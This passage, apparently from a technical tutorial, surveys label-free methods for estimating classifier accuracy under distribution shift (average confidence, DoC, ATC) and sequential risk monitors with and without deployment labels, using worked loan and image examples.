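The bias of the estimate is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. As with the Brier loss, overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others. The expected calibration error averages the absolute values of the gaps, so the bias can't be larger than this error.

It's risky to rely on overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75. If the first kind grows to 80% of the predictions, the mean confidence rises to 0.84 but the accuracy rises only to 0.78.

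Even a perfectly calibrated model can lose its calibration when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a lender's model has a confidence of 0.8 in each of its predictions for two groups of borrowers, and is right for 90% of the salaried borrowers and 70% of the self-employed ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated. If all the new borrowers are self-employed, it is right only 70% of the time, although nobody's chance of repaying has changed. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on source data often lose their calibration under covariate shift.

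A cleverer estimator can't avoid the problem altogether. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proves for two classes that a perfect method for calibrating models on unlabelled deployment data would yield a perfect accuracy estimator, and that a perfect accuracy estimator would yield a perfect calibration method. The second result holds because an estimator that gives the exact accuracy on any set of inputs could be applied to all the inputs that share one score. Its output would show what share of them belongs to each class, and that share is the calibrated probability for the score.

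### Two corrections that use source labels

Both of the main rivals to average confidence use the labelled source data to correct for a model that is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose we have ten source predictions, of which two are wrong, and ten deployment predictions without labels. Their confidences, in descending order, are:

| Data | Confidences | Mean | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
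| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.821 | 20% |
| Deployment | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.77, 0.71, 0.64, 0.60, 0.58, 0.52 | 0.749 | unknown |

Average confidence puts the deployment accuracy at 74.9%, which is an error rate of about 25%.

The difference of confidences, or DoC, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean deployment confidence).

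In this example, the accuracy estimate is 0.80 − (0.821 − 0.749) = 0.728, so the estimated error rate is about 27%. The model was overconfident by 0.021 on the source data, and DoC assumes that it is overconfident by the same amount on the new data. If the model was calibrated on the source data, DoC and average confidence give the same estimate.

DoC beats average confidence when the deployment gap has the same sign as the source gap and is more than half as large. Kivimäki and colleagues say that the gap has to grow, but that condition is stricter than necessary. If overconfidence falls from 0.07 to 0.05, average confidence is off by 0.05 and DoC by 0.02.

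A more elaborate version of DoC adds different kinds of artificial noise to the training data to make several shifted datasets. It then fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence, but the fitted relationship covers only the kinds of shift that were simulated.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces averaging with counting:

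1. Measure the error rate on the source data. Here it is 20%.
2. Find a cutoff such that the share of source predictions with lower confidence equals that error rate. Any value between 0.62 and 0.70 leaves two of the ten below it, so take 0.65.
3. Report the share of deployment predictions below the cutoff as the estimated error rate. Four of the ten are below 0.65, so the estimate is 40%.

The three methods therefore give 25%, 27% and 40% for the same batch, and the table can't tell us which is closest.

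ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if some predictions below the cutoff are right and some above it are wrong. If the two source mistakes had confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, ATC would count the mistake at 0.95 as right and the correct answer at 0.62 as wrong, and the two errors would cancel. The method works in deployment if such errors still cancel there. ATC also depends only on the order of the confidences, not their exact values. Squaring every confidence would leave its estimate unchanged, because the cutoff would move with the scores, but would change the average confidence a lot.

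But this also means that ATC can go wrong with a perfectly calibrated model. A calibrated prediction with confidence 0.6 has a 40% chance of being wrong, but ATC counts it as a whole error. When such predictions become more common, ATC overestimates the drop in accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated calibrated confidences and gradually made low-confidence predictions more common, which lowered the accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence followed the decline, while ATC's estimates fell increasingly below the true accuracy. ATC can also miss a decline. If many predictions drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.75, they stay above the cutoff in the table, so ATC's estimate doesn't change.

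Garg and colleagues analyse ATC in a simple case where the classifier relies on one feature that determines the class and another that only tends to accompany it, as a pasture tends to accompany a cow. If only the strength of that association changes, the cutoff stays valid and ATC estimates the accuracy correctly. If the range of the first feature shrinks, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

### Tests under input shift

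To compare the three methods, Kivimäki and colleagues needed shifts in which only the inputs changed. They knew of no suitable real tabular dataset, so they generated data with two features and two classes. In one task the ideal boundary between the classes was a straight line, and in the other the label depended on the distance from a circle. Some regions were easy to predict and others hard. Hard cases made up 20% of the training data, and they raised that share in the test data from 20% to 40%, 50% and 60%.

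They trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, and ran each one with its raw confidences and again after recalibrating it on 25,000 source examples. For every combination they drew 1,000 batches of 500 predictions. The average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Estimator | Linear task, raw | Linear task, recalibrated | Circular task, raw | Circular task, recalibrated |
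|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| DoC | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

DoC here is the simple version without a regression. Recalibrated average confidence did about as well as possible on the linear task. When a model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on a batch of 500 differs from 90% by about one percentage point on average, and an estimator without labels can't predict most of that difference.

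A useful estimator should at least beat the assumption that accuracy has not changed. At the largest shift in the linear task, most models had lost about three points of accuracy. Recalibrated average confidence was off by 1.1 to 2.9 points, depending on the model. ATC was off by more than six points for most models, so the source accuracy would have been a better estimate.

Some classifiers did not follow the averages. For the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, ATC had the smallest error at the largest linear shift: 1.6 points with raw confidences, against 2.9 for recalibrated average confidence. ATC did worst with the nearest-neighbour classifier, where it was off by 22 points on the linear task even before any shift. That classifier's confidence is a share of votes among a few neighbours, so it takes only a few values, and there may be no cutoff that matches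 the source error. Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in all cases.

Average confidence failed worst on the circular task. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so it was a poor model even before the shift, with 80.1% accuracy. After recalibration, its calibration error on the source data was just 0.1 points, so nothing there indicated that the estimate would fail. At the largest shift, accuracy fell to 51.8%, little better than chance, and average confidence was off by 26.8 points, missing almost the whole decline. This happened even though the relationship between inputs and labels had not changed.

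For recalibrated average confidence, estimation error closely followed calibration error in deployment. Across models and degrees of shift, the correlation between the two was 0.980 on the linear task and 0.991 on the circular one. For recalibrated ATC, it was only 0.263 and 0.611. The correlations for average confidence are high partly because its bias is an average of calibration gaps. The circular task also includes two models that did badly on both measures, which raises the correlation. Still, engineers can improve this estimate by keeping the model calibrated under shift.

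It may also explain an old disagreement. The researchers who proposed DoC in 2021 found that average confidence did worse after recalibration, while Garg and colleagues found that recalibration helped in almost every test. Neither group reported how well calibrated its models were, before or after. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect differences in calibration explain the conflicting results.

### What became of ATC's early lead

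ATC did much better than this when it was introduced in 2022. Garg and colleagues tested it mostly on neural networks that classify images, along with some text classifiers, and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On new photographs collected to imitate the ImageNet test set, recalibrated average confidence was off by 6.0 points, DoC by 5.8 and the best version of ATC by 0.8. That version replaces confidence with negative entropy, a score that uses all the class probabilities. All the methods did poorly when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as new breeds of animal. In one such test, ATC was off by 11.4 points and average confidence by 26.1.

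Later comparisons are mixed. Moreo trained language models to judge whether reviews were positive, then gradually replaced reviews from the training site with reviews from another site. The regression version of DoC had the best average rank, followed by ATC, but the difference was not statistically significant. When one model moved from Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, ATC's estimate was off by 2.6 points, while assuming no change in accuracy gave an error of 11.3 points. When the same kind of model moved from Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb, ATC was off by 5.4 points, while assuming no change gave an error of 2.5.

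Moreo found that LEAP, a method that assumes label shift, did best under label shift. DoC was close behind, but it was helped by Moreo fitting its regression on practice batches with the same kind of label shift as the test. ATC came third. On the reviews, where the shift was in the inputs, LEAP was no better than assuming no change.

ATC has remained more accurate than the other two methods on images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three classification tasks with 197 shifts, including photographs of skin lesions from seven other collections. The average error was 4.4 points for ATC, 7.3 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.4 for DoC.

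The training data contained many examples of some classes and few of others. Models trained this way tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, and a single correction for all classes can't fix both. Li and colleagues fitted a separate cutoff for each predicted class, which reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. But when the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the class-by-class corrections reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

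ATC seems a reasonable first choice for image classifiers whose confidence is badly calibrated, and average confidence for tabular models recalibrated with plenty of data, but this is a guess based on a handful of benchmarks. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that a shift can change the relationship between confidence and errors, in which case both methods can be wrong.

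### Estimating other measures than accuracy

Accuracy barely reflects how well a model detects a rare class. If 2% of loans default, a model that never predicts a default is 98% accurate. The F1 score focuses on the rare class and equals TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP is the number of defaults the model caught, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of defaults it missed.

Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, describe how NannyML's library estimates these counts without labels. Each prediction contributes a fraction to two of them. Suppose five loans have default probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model predicts a default at 0.5 or above:

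- The two predicted defaults contribute 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 expected true positives and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 expected false positives.
- The other three contribute 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 expected false negatives and 2.3 expected true negatives.

The estimated F1 score is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.55) = 0.74. The estimated accuracy is (1.6 + 2.3)/5 = 0.78, which is the average confidence again.

Humphrey and colleagues tried this on quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. They trained three models on objects from one part of the sky and applied them to the rest. The F1 score was around 0.8 over most of the sky but fell to about 0.2 in two regions where Milky Way stars crowd the view. The estimates followed both drops, with an average relative error of 11% to 12%. The method assumes calibrated probabilities and no concept shift, and they report that it was less accurate in preliminary tests on other data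 with concept shift.

Li and colleagues had much less success estimating F1. In their image tasks, the standard methods' estimates were off by an average of 6.6 points for accuracy and 21.3 for F1. Fitting the corrections separately for each class reduced the F1 error to 14.0. The F1 score of a rare class depends on a small number of predictions, so the estimate can be far off even when the average confidence over all classes is about right.

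### Why no method can work for every shift

All these methods assume something about the labels in deployment, and the theorem by Garg and colleagues shows that they must. Even if we know the source distribution and the deployment inputs completely, we can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible distribution of labels given the input.

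If only one label distribution fits everything we know, we can calculate any classifier's error from it. If two distributions, A and B, both fit, they must disagree about the label probabilities for some inputs. With two classes, we can build a classifier that predicts the class less likely under A than under B on each of those inputs. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the unlabelled data look the same either way, so we can't determine its error.

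Anyone who knew the label distribution for each input could also write down the best possible classifier. In this sense, estimating the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best one.

The example with two bell curves shows how large the ambiguity can be. In it, the results of a blood test average −1 for healthy people and +1 for sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Half of the source patients are sick. A classifier that calls everyone with a result above 1 sick is wrong 26.1% of the time. In deployment the results shift downwards and look like a mixture of 90% from the healthy curve and 10% from the sick one.

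One explanation is label shift, with only 10% of the new patients sick. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of the healthy patients and misses half of the sick ones, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 7.0%. The other explanation is covariate shift, in which a patient with a given result is as likely to be sick as before. A patient with a result of 0 then still has a 50% chance of being sick, compared with 10% under label shift. The classifier's error rate is then 21.6%.

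Averaging confidence in effect assumes the second explanation. If a model had learned the correct source probabilities, averaging the probabilities of its own answers would give an estimated error rate of 21.6%. That estimate would be three times too high if the shift were actually label shift.

Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but this rests on a sign error in their derivation. For example, both error rates are 15.9% if the cutoff is 0 instead of 1. The theorem isn't affected, because it only requires one classifier for which the error rates differ.

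The result still allows methods that state their assumption. Under covariate shift, an engineer can reweight the source data. For example, if self-employed borrowers are twice as common in deployment, each one in the source data counts double. This works as long as the source data contain every kind of input that occurs in deployment. Under label shift, the engineer reweights the classes instead, and can usually estimate the new class frequencies from the unlabelled data.

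The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates in practice. ATC can do well on dozens of benchmarks if their shifts happen to suit it, although this doesn't guarantee that it will do well on the next one. The theorem also applies only when there are no deployment labels. Labels for even a small random sample of the deployment data give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, whatever the shift.

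## A monitor that sees no deployment labels

To turn an accuracy estimate into a monitor, we need a rule for when to raise the alarm. The rule has to allow for sampling error and for repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas worked out such a rule for models whose true labels arrive during use, and the label-free monitors reuse most of it.

### The monitor with labels

From the labelled source data, the monitor calculates an upper bound U on the source risk. From the deployment losses up to time t, it calculates a lower bound L on the running risk, which is the average of the risks at all times so far. It raises an alarm when

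L > U + tolerance.

Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 source examples. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 examples gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, so let U be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the running error rate is above 17.5%. Ten mistakes in the first 50 predictions would not set it off, because the lower bound from so few predictions is far below the observed 20%.

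If the alarm sounds while the running risk is still within the tolerance, then L is above the true running risk, U is below the true source risk, or both. If each bound fails with a probability of at most 10%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%. The argument requires independent data and a bounded loss, but it works for any kind of shift.

Because the monitor tracks losses, it can ignore changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, moved them sideways or drew zigzags over them, and only the sideways moves consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points. They also tried a method that tests for any departure from a stable distribution, and it behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless.

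However, a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a model is wrong on 10% of its first 10,000 predictions and 40% of later ones, the running error rate takes another 2,000 predictions to reach 15%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the current risk instead. It also uses labels, but mentions label-free monitoring as a possible extension.

### Why ordinary tests raise too many false alarms

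An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. If the bound has a 10% chance of failing and is recomputed as data arrives, it can fail at each check. If ten checks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65%. Real checks share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with random losses that were 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. They calculated an ordinary 90% lower bound at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single size, the bound failed about as often as it should. But it had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of runs.

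The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 10% among the checks. If the first check gets 5%, the second 2.5% and so on, the tenth gets about 0.01%, and the bound stops getting tighter as data accumulate. Shrinking the shares more slowly helps, but the bound is still too cautious because the correction doesn't account for the overlap between checks.

An anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once, with a fixed total probability of failure. One way to construct it uses a betting argument. A gambler who doubts that a model's error rate is 15% or less starts with $1. Every wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85 and every right one multiplies it by 0.85. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the expected multiplier is

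0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1,

so the bets are fair, and with a lower error rate they lose money on average. Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The monitor can therefore reject "15% or less" as soon as the money reaches $20. If the true error rate is 30%, this takes about 45 labelled predictions on average.

The smallest error rate not ruled out after repeating the bet against every possible rate is a lower bound on the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this type of bound when the deployment risk is constant. When the risk drifts, they use another anytime-valid bound that allows the average risk to change.

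### Predicting the errors with a second model

Without labels, a monitor needs a loss proxy, a number meant to be high when the true loss is high. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task. If the first model fails mainly on one group of people, the second model only has to recognise that group.

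The predicted errors would be poor substitutes for the true ones in the labelled monitor. In tests on four tabular datasets, they explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore count large predicted errors instead of averaging all of them. They set one cutoff above which a true error counts as large and another for predicted errors, and flag every input whose predicted error is above the second cutoff. On source data, they look for the pair of cutoffs that catches the most large true errors while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%. In deployment, they monitor how often inputs are flagged.

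| Test | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts, four datasets | Averaging predicted errors | 67% | 41% |
| | Counting flags | 83% | 11% |
| US census data, other states and years | Averaging predicted errors | 1% | 19% |
| | Counting flags | 48% | 1.9% |

The comparison on artificial shifts is not quite fair, because Amoukou and colleagues scored each method against a version of itself that used true errors, and the two versions flagged different shifts as harmful. Of 7,273 shifts, the averaging version flagged 1,218 and the counting version flagged 2,971. The census test is fairer because it applied one definition of harm, any rise in the model's error, to both methods. Counting was clearly better there, although it still missed half of the harmful shifts.

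### Turning confidence into a lower bound

Schirmer and colleagues do without the second model. They monitor image classifiers that use test-time adaptation, which means that the classifier updates its own parameters on unlabelled deployment data. Their loss proxy is the classifier's uncertainty,

u = 1 − max f,

which is 1 minus the confidence. The monitor flags a prediction when u is above a threshold λ. With λ = 0.3, it flags every prediction with confidence below 0.7.

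Under 0–1 loss, every prediction then falls into one of four groups:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Let TP, FP and FN stand for these groups' shares of all deployment predictions so far, and let FP₀ be the false-positive share on source data. The bound follows in four steps:

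1. The error rate is TP + FN.
2. The flag rate is TP + FP, so TP = flag rate − FP.
3. Substituting this into the error rate gives error rate = flag rate − FP + FN.
4. If FP ≤ FP₀ + FN, then **error rate ≥ flag rate − FP₀**.

The monitor can observe the flag rate without labels, and it can estimate FP₀ from labelled source data. It can't observe FP or FN, so step 4 needs an assumption. In words, right answers with a flag may become more common than they were on source data, but only by as much as the share of wrong answers without a flag. In symbols, with z for the 0–1 loss and k for the time step, the assumption is

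(1/t) Σ P_k(u_k > λ_k, z_k = 0) ≤ P_0(u_0 > λ_0, z_0 = 0) + (1/t) Σ P_k(u_k ≤ λ_k, z_k = 1),

where the sums run from k = 1 to t. It has to hold at every time t.

Amoukou and colleagues use a similar derivation but drop FN, so they have to assume that FP ≤ FP₀. This assumption is stricter, since FN can't be negative.

The method resembles ATC, which also counts predictions below a confidence cutoff. ATC uses the flag rate itself as the estimated error rate, whereas the monitor subtracts FP₀ to get a lower bound, which keeps false alarms few.

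### A worked example

Suppose a lender's classifier is wrong on 10% of source loans, and the lender tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The table shows the source data and three possible deployments, ignoring sampling error. All figures are percentages of predictions.

| Data | Flagged and wrong (TP) | Flagged but right (FP) | Wrong, no flag (FN) | Error rate | Flag rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
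| Source | 7 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Harder loans | 21 | 9 | 6 | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar but easy loans | 8 | 22 | 3 | 11 | 30 | 25 |
| Same loans, new outcomes | 7 | 5 | 33 | 40 | 12 | 7 |

With the harder loans, FP is 9, which is less than FP₀ + FN = 5 + 6 = 11, so the assumption holds. The lower bound of 25% is just below the true error rate of 27%. The bound is above the 15% limit, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. The stricter assumption would fail here, because 9 is greater than 5.

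With the unfamiliar loans, the classifier is less confident but almost as accurate as before. FP is now 22, far above 5 + 3 = 8, so the assumption fails. The "lower bound" is more than twice the true error rate, and the monitor raises a false alarm. It can't distinguish these loans from the harder ones, because the flag rate is 30% in both cases.

The last row is a pure concept shift, so the flag rate stays at 12% and the monitor raises no alarm even though 40% of the forecasts are wrong. The assumption still holds easily, since 5 is less than 5 + 33. The assumption protects only against false alarms. Confident mistakes, which are the ones the monitor misses, make it easier to satisfy.

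Sampling error makes the monitor slower. With 1,000 source examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.039 to the source error rate and another 0.039 to FP₀. The flag rate then has to exceed

(0.10 + 0.039) + 0.05 + (0.05 + 0.039) = 0.278,

plus a margin for the deployment data. At a flag rate of 30%, the monitor would probably need a few thousand predictions before it raised an alarm.

### Why ranking matters more than calibration

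The flags depend only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, so only the order of the confidences matters, as with ATC. A badly overconfident model can therefore work well, as long as its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Schirmer and colleagues call ranking a much weaker requirement than calibration.

But good ranking on each dataset isn't enough, because the same threshold also has to separate right answers from wrong ones when the data change. Suppose noise in the images lowers the confidence of every right answer from 0.9 to 0.65 and of every wrong one from 0.6 to 0.5. The ranking is still perfect, but a monitor with a cutoff of 0.7, which flagged only the wrong answers before, would now flag the right ones too.

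Calibration isn't sufficient either. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 10% of its source predictions a confidence of 0.6 and the rest a confidence of 0.97, for an error rate of 6.7%. If the monitor flags the low-confidence group, FP₀ is 6%, because 60% of the flagged 10% are right. If that group doubles to 20% of predictions in deployment and the model stays calibrated, the true error rate rises to 10.4%. The increase is within a tolerance of five points, but the bound is 20% − 6% = 14%, which would cause a false alarm with enough data. One minus the average confidence would have given the exact error rate.

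Neither method is safer in general, because averaging relies on the confidence values being right and counting relies on the errors around the threshold staying in balance.

### Resetting the threshold as the model adapts

Adaptation changes a model's confidence even when its accuracy stays the same. TENT, a widely used method, updates a network's normalization layers so that its predictions have lower entropy, which makes the model more confident. If the threshold stayed fixed, the monitor would flag fewer and fewer predictions.

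Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after every update:

1. Before deployment, they run the original model on 1,000 labelled source examples and choose the threshold with the highest F1 score for detecting wrong answers.
2. After each update, they run the adapted model on the same 1,000 examples.
3. They choose the threshold that now gives the highest F1 score and use it to flag the current batch of deployment data.

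The reset corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the data, because it uses only source examples. It also takes a lot of computation. With batches of 32 images, the adapted model has to process about 31 source images for every new one. Schirmer and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 100 source examples and found little difference, except that the alarm came slightly later when the shift grew gradually.

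### What changes for the Brier loss

The Brier loss has no natural division into right and wrong, so the monitor needs a second threshold, τ, above which a loss counts as high. Each high loss is at least τ and the others are at least 0, which gives

risk ≥ τ × P(loss > τ).

This is Markov's inequality. The rest of the derivation is the same as before, with "high loss" in place of "wrong", and gives the bound τ × (flag rate − FP₀).

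Multiplying by τ makes the monitor much less sensitive. The four loans in the loan table had a Brier score of 0.185. If τ is 0.4, only loan 2 has a high loss, so Markov's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A monitor that starts 0.085 too low is very unlikely to detect a rise of 0.01.

To fix this, Schirmer and colleagues apply the same inequality to the source risk. Both sides of the comparison then contain τ, and dividing by τ leaves a test of whether high losses have become more common. With τ = 0.4, a tolerance of 0.01 in the Brier score becomes 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, in the share of high losses.

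This makes the alarm more sensitive, but the alarm no longer tests the Brier score. If every loss rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the Brier score would triple while the share of losses above 0.4 stayed at zero. The model's owner also doesn't choose τ, which comes from the same F1 search as the first threshold. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret.

### Tests on noisy, old and distant images

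In their first experiment, Schirmer and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gradually added noise to its inputs, using images from ImageNet-C, which has five levels of severity. They monitored both the original model and a version adapted with TENT, each under 0–1 loss (with a tolerance of 0.05) and Brier loss (with a tolerance of 0.01). They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

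TENT delayed the violation of the risk limit but did not prevent it. A monitor with all the labels detected the violation first, and the label-free bound detected it soon after. The assumption held throughout.

The experiment also tested uncorrected confidence using the plug-in bound, which puts each prediction's uncertainty into the labelled monitor as if it were the true loss. This amounts to monitoring average confidence, with a margin for sampling error. Across two models and two losses, the plug-in bound missed the violation in three of the four cases. For the Brier loss, the soft self-label estimate ½(1 − ‖f‖²) would have done no better, because it is never larger than 1 − max f.

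Further tests under 0–1 loss used four adaptation methods, TENT, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, on four streams of images:

| Images | Did the true risk cross the limit? | Label-free monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without noise | No | Silent |
| ImageNet-C at severity 5 | Yes, at once | Alarm in fewer than 25 batches |
| Yearbook: school portraits, trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Yes | Alarm |
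| FMoW: satellite images, trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No, but it rose steadily | Silent |

The plug-in bound missed the violation on Yearbook with every adaptation method. It also raised a false alarm on the noise-free images with CoTTA, which updates all of a model's parameters. Elsewhere its estimates were reasonable, including at severity 5, so raw confidence is of some use. But its errors went in both directions, and a user couldn't have predicted which from the unlabelled data. The comparison left out DoC's correction for overconfidence on source data, so it's hard to know how much of the error came from ordinary miscalibration that a few source labels could have fixed.

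Amoukou and colleagues' bound also did poorly in these tests, and its stricter assumption failed in nearly every setting. However, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the learned error estimator with the classifier's own uncertainty, so they did not test the full method.

### Why the monitor could detect a collapsed model

Test-time adaptation can make a model collapse, so that it assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes. This should be hard for a confidence-based monitor to detect, because the confidence comes from the collapsed model.

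Schirmer and colleagues caused a collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy images. They set the tolerance at 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. After a few updates, the model gave the same answer for every image, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the monitor raised no alarm.

The threshold reset probably explains this success. A model that gives one answer for everything is wrong on almost all of the labelled source examples, which cover 1,000 classes. The threshold with the highest F1 score then flags nearly everything, however confident the model is. If this is right, the source labels revealed the collapse and the model's confidence contributed little. Measuring the adapted model's accuracy on those 1,000 examples should also have revealed it.

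### Where confidence was a poor proxy

The assumption failed persistently in one case, the original model without adaptation at severity 5. Under 0–1 loss, this means the supposed lower bound was above the true error rate. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the failure to the threshold, which stays fixed if the model doesn't change. The true risk was far over the limit, so the alarm was correct anyway, but the same failure under a milder shift could cause a false alarm.

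Zhang and colleagues found the opposite failure in Schirmer and colleagues' monitor. They gradually added noise to the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and monitored a classifier that did not adapt. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' own monitor, which received one true label per step, raised an alarm at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raised none before the experiment ended, although it received many more images. Zhang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and Schirmer and colleagues had left thresholds for unadapted models to future work. The gap is still important because many deployed models don't adapt.

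Confidence also failed for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only a network's last layer. That layer holds a prototype for each class, a typical pattern of features that the network compares with each image. Both methods rescale the prototypes at every step, and Schirmer and colleagues suspect that this makes the confidence nearly the same for all images early in the adaptation, so that the threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The bound became so loose that the alarm failed even at severity 5.

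Replacing confidence with the distance between an image's features and the nearest prototype gave tighter bounds. The energy score, a popular measure for detecting unusual inputs, gave looser bounds than confidence when Schirmer and colleagues tried it with other adaptation methods. They think this is because it indicates whether an input is unusual, while a monitor has to detect wrong answers. Without labels, a user can't tell whether an alarm is silent because it failed or because the model is working well, and so wouldn't know to pick a better proxy.

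### An assumption that needs labels to check

Zhang and colleagues object that calibration assumptions are difficult to validate. Schirmer and colleagues' method is based on ranking rather than calibration, but its assumption is also difficult to validate. They concede that checking it requires labelled deployment data, but reply that it held in nearly all of their tests. They hope that future work will find warning signs that need no labels.

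The reply offers some reassurance to a user whose data resemble those tests. But under 0–1 loss, assuming that FP ≤ FP₀ + FN is the same as assuming that the bound is correct. The error rate always equals the flag rate − FP + FN, so the inequality holds exactly when the bound is at or below the error rate. Warning signs might reveal some failures, but they can't show for every shift whether the bound holds, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates.

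Amoukou and colleagues report that their assumption held in only about half of their tests. In the rest, FP usually exceeded FP₀ by less than 0.01. They consider this small compared with their permitted false-alarm rate of 0.2, but the tolerance is a better comparison because an excess in FP can raise the bound by the same amount. An excess of 0.01 does little harm if the owner tolerates a rise of 0.05, but it matters if the tolerance is zero, as it was in these experiments.

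The alarm can also come too late. Schirmer and colleagues note that even the delays in their successful tests might be too long where missing a failure is much worse than a false alarm. For such uses, they suggest a weaker guarantee that only limits how often false alarms occur on average.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives a real example of similar shifts with different effects. A model that predicts income from census data was wrong 17.1% of the time in California. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A model's confidence might distinguish the two places even though the size of the shift doesn't. Cao's monitor deliberately bases its alarm only on the labels it buys, and uses a shift in the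 inputs only as a reason to buy more.

The shift in the inputs is still useful because it can reveal a harmful change sooner. A monitor that requests one label for every 100 predictions may go 99 predictions after a change without a new label. Cao proves that no rule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of this order, while a rule that also uses the inputs can, if the harmful change affects them. However, harmless shifts led the monitor to request almost every label in Cao's experiments.

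## A monitor that checks its own labels against a few true ones

A monitor without deployment labels relies on an assumption that can't be checked without them. If the model's owner can pay for a few deployment labels, the owner can also use them to correct the surrogate labels directly. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a general way to do this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a model that can predict many more. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a monitor.

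### Correcting the surrogate losses

Let u be the true loss of a prediction and ũ the surrogate loss, which uses a surrogate label instead of the true one. PPI takes the average surrogate loss over N unlabelled examples. It then adds the average difference between true and surrogate loss over n labelled examples:

estimate = (1/N) Σ ũ (unlabelled) + (1/n) Σ (u − ũ) (labelled).

The four finished loans in the loan table can serve as the labelled sample. The surrogates here are hard self-labels, and the loss is the Brier loss:

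| Loan | True loss u | Surrogate loss ũ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.070 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.185** | **0.060** | **0.125** |

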